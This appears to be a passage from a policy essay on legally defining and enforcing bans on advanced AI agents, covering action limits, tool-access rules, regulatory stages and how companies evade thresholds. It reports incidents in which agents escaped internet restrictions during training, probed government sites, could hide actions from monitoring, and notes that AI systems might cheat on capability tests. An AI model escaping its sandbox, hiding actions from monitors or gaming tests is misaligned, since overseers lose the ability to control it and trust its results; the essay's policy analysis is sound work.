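The count also depends on a complete record of the agent's actions. Osogami suggests designing the agent to track its own actions and stop at the limit, perhaps by making this part of its objective. It would be safer for the scaffold to count the actions, since undercounting would let an agent keep working on its task past the limit. The scaffold's record may still have gaps. METR and Redwood Research found a weakness in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the two organizations that it had patched every vulnerability affecting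 its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

Under his scheme, a company would file a list of the actions its agent may take, the number it may take without human intervention, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. These documents would help a licensing authority even if the theory behind the limit is weak, because the company would have to decide in advance what its agent is allowed to do.

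### Tool access as a line

Instead of setting a numerical threshold, a legislature could base a ban on whether a capable model has permission to use tools. OpenAI adopted such a rule for itself in September 2026. After an agent in a training run got past its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, the company paused "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Inference means running a trained model.

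If the same wording were law, the coding agent would have to stop, but the reasoning model could keep answering questions in text. An oracle that searched a database before answering would also have to stop if it used one of the most capable models. A weak model with a command line could continue. This is a fairly sensible division for such a short rule.

But the half-sentence is too imprecise for a statute. "With tool-use" could describe all three activities or only the last, so it is unclear whether training without tools had to stop. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) describes a halt to training in general. "Defined broadly" leaves unclear whether a calculator is a tool. OpenAI could settle such questions with an internal message, but a company facing prosecution would argue about them.

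An earlier pause had a clearer boundary. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if the run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of executing code, then decided workload by workload what could resume, much like a small licensing system.

OpenAI has also combined tool access with a minimum level of capability. In August it required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involved tools, for models of "Sol capability or higher", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. A ban that used both conditions would exempt a simple homework helper that uses a tool for arithmetic, and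 also a powerful model that only writes text. But "Sol capability" has the same legal weakness as METR's estimates, because people can disagree about how capable Sol is.

The September pause was short. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that RL training and internal use of the models resumed on 1 October, with no internet access during training. The restriction on training had therefore narrowed from tools in general to internet access.

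A rule about permission works only if the system can't do more than its developer has permitted. In September, a configuration error had given the model limited internet access, although on paper it had none. A statute should refer to what a system can actually reach, but developers don't always know this, and one could sincerely certify that a model had no internet access and be wrong. When OpenAI tested its new defences by having teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, the agents found previously unknown flaws. The company also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, that could let attackers run their own code on affected systems.

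A company can also apply the rule to its own computers more easily than a government can apply it to everyone, because customers can run private scaffolds.

### Training, release, access and deployment

The choice among these thresholds partly decides the stage at which a ban can apply, because a regulator can check some earlier than others. Before training starts, the regulator knows the planned compute and the training objective but can only guess at the time horizon. It can measure the time horizon once the model exists, and can check tools and action limits only after somebody has built a system around the model.

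Cohen would apply his ban at the training stage because he doubts that tests of a finished planner could show it was safe. The ban would therefore depend on the least informative measurements.

A rule at the **release** stage would let the developer build and study the model, but not publish its weights. Cohen defended SB 1047 partly on these grounds. When academics worried that the bill would deprive them of open models to study, he replied that it would discourage the release only of models with a substantial risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or half a billion dollars in damage. He compared publishing those models for research to releasing a pathogen into the wild so that scientists can study it. The regulator could use test results at this stage, which is its last chance to keep the weights out of circulation.

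**Provider access** is more flexible. If a company keeps the weights and sells access, a regulator can allow text answers first, then tools, then longer unattended runs, and can withdraw permission if something goes wrong. Osogami's gradual extensions suit this stage best because the provider can stop every customer's agent at once, at least if it also runs the scaffold.

A rule at the **deployment** stage applies when somebody puts a system into use. The prohibitions in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act cover placing certain systems on the market, putting them into service and using them. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that a company can still build such systems internally.

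### Regulating only uses

Some people think governments should intervene at deployment, regulating uses rather than models. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, come close to this position in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that the main defences against misuse belong downstream of the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a shop from a fraudster, whereas an email provider can see that the message went to a million strangers with a suspicious link. They also oppose keeping powerful models in few hands, which concentrates power and fails badly once a model leaks. They would rather make society resilient to misuse and accidents.

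This approach has a large practical advantage because existing regulators already know what a safe medical device or a fair loan looks like, and they wouldn't need to decide what an agent is. It is convincing for most current uses of agents, including shopping and answering email.

The case for regulating uses is much less convincing for harm that occurs before deployment. IFP, an American think tank, notes that the agents in the July break-in were instances of unreleased models. OpenAI had no customers for them, so a law about products would not have applied. Supporters of regulating uses could correctly reply that running a model in a test is also a use. But the September incident happened during training. In reinforcement learning with tools, a model acts on other systems thousands of times while the developer is still adjusting its weights, so the developer is building an agent and using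 it at the same time. A law that covered every use would have to cover this kind of training, which would make it much closer to what Cohen wants than it sounds.

IFP suggests limiting particular activities instead of particular systems. Experts would set thresholds for the kinds of automated AI research most likely to cause severe harm. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff to safety research or to new applications of existing models. This avoids the argument over which models are agents, because the limits depend on what a company does with its models. However, IFP leaves the thresholds to later analysis, and an incentive to move resources is much weaker than a ban.

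### How companies would avoid a threshold

The LessWrong essay argues that any ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI) must set measurable limits that apply before harm occurs. A definition such as "AI that could cause extinction" can't be enforced afterwards, because nobody would be left to enforce it. The essay takes as its model arms control limits, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres. It suggests comparable limits on an AI system's abilities, such as copying itself without help or systematically deceiving people.

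An AI threshold is harder to measure than a plutonium threshold, because an inspector can weigh plutonium, while an AI system might cheat on a test. International inspectors use the 8-kilogram figure as the amount of plutonium from which somebody might make a bomb. It isn't a legal limit on possession, and they monitor smaller quantities too.

The essay is more persuasive about how companies respond to limits. Multinationals arrange their affairs to pay as little tax as they legally can. According to the essay, lawyers at AI companies would treat a compute limit the same way, and any fines would become a cost of doing business. The lawyers would have several methods available.

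The easiest way to evade a ban is **relabelling**, such as calling an agent a workflow or an RL-trained planner a research assistant. A statute can deal with this by defining its terms through facts that don't depend on the label, such as the system's training records and its connections to other software.

**Dividing a system among firms** is harder to prevent. One company could train the model, another write the scaffold and a third supply the tools, each selling something legal. Firms can also divide the compute if one trains a base model to just under the limit and another continues from there. The law would have to add up the contributions along the chain, as Osogami's action graphs do for agents, and require each firm to pass on its records. Independent firms that don't know about each other would still be a problem, and punishing them for the combined result would be unfair.

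A limit on autonomous action would fail if people approved further actions without checking them. Suppose an agent may take 100 actions before a person approves the next 100. A job with 10,000 actions needs 99 approvals, and someone who spends three seconds on each can give them all in about five minutes. Osogami expects careful supervision once an agent reaches its limit, but a law would need a test for it. An inspector could check how long reviewers spend on each request and how often they refuse, or occasionally insert a harmful request to see whether anyone rejects it.

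Finally, a developer can **train to just under a limit**. A model trained with 9.9 × 10^24 operations is practically as capable as one trained with 10^25, and a company can make up the difference with better data or more computing at run time. If the limit is on task length, a developer could test the model with the prompts and scaffold that give the shortest horizon. Lowering the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because companies can stay just under the new one.

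European law partly avoids this by treating 10^25 as a presumption. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model is harmless, and the European Commission can designate a model below it. The same approach would suit licensing. A criminal ban could not give officials this freedom, because developers need to know beforehand what is illegal. But a clearer line also makes it easier for developers to stop just short of it.
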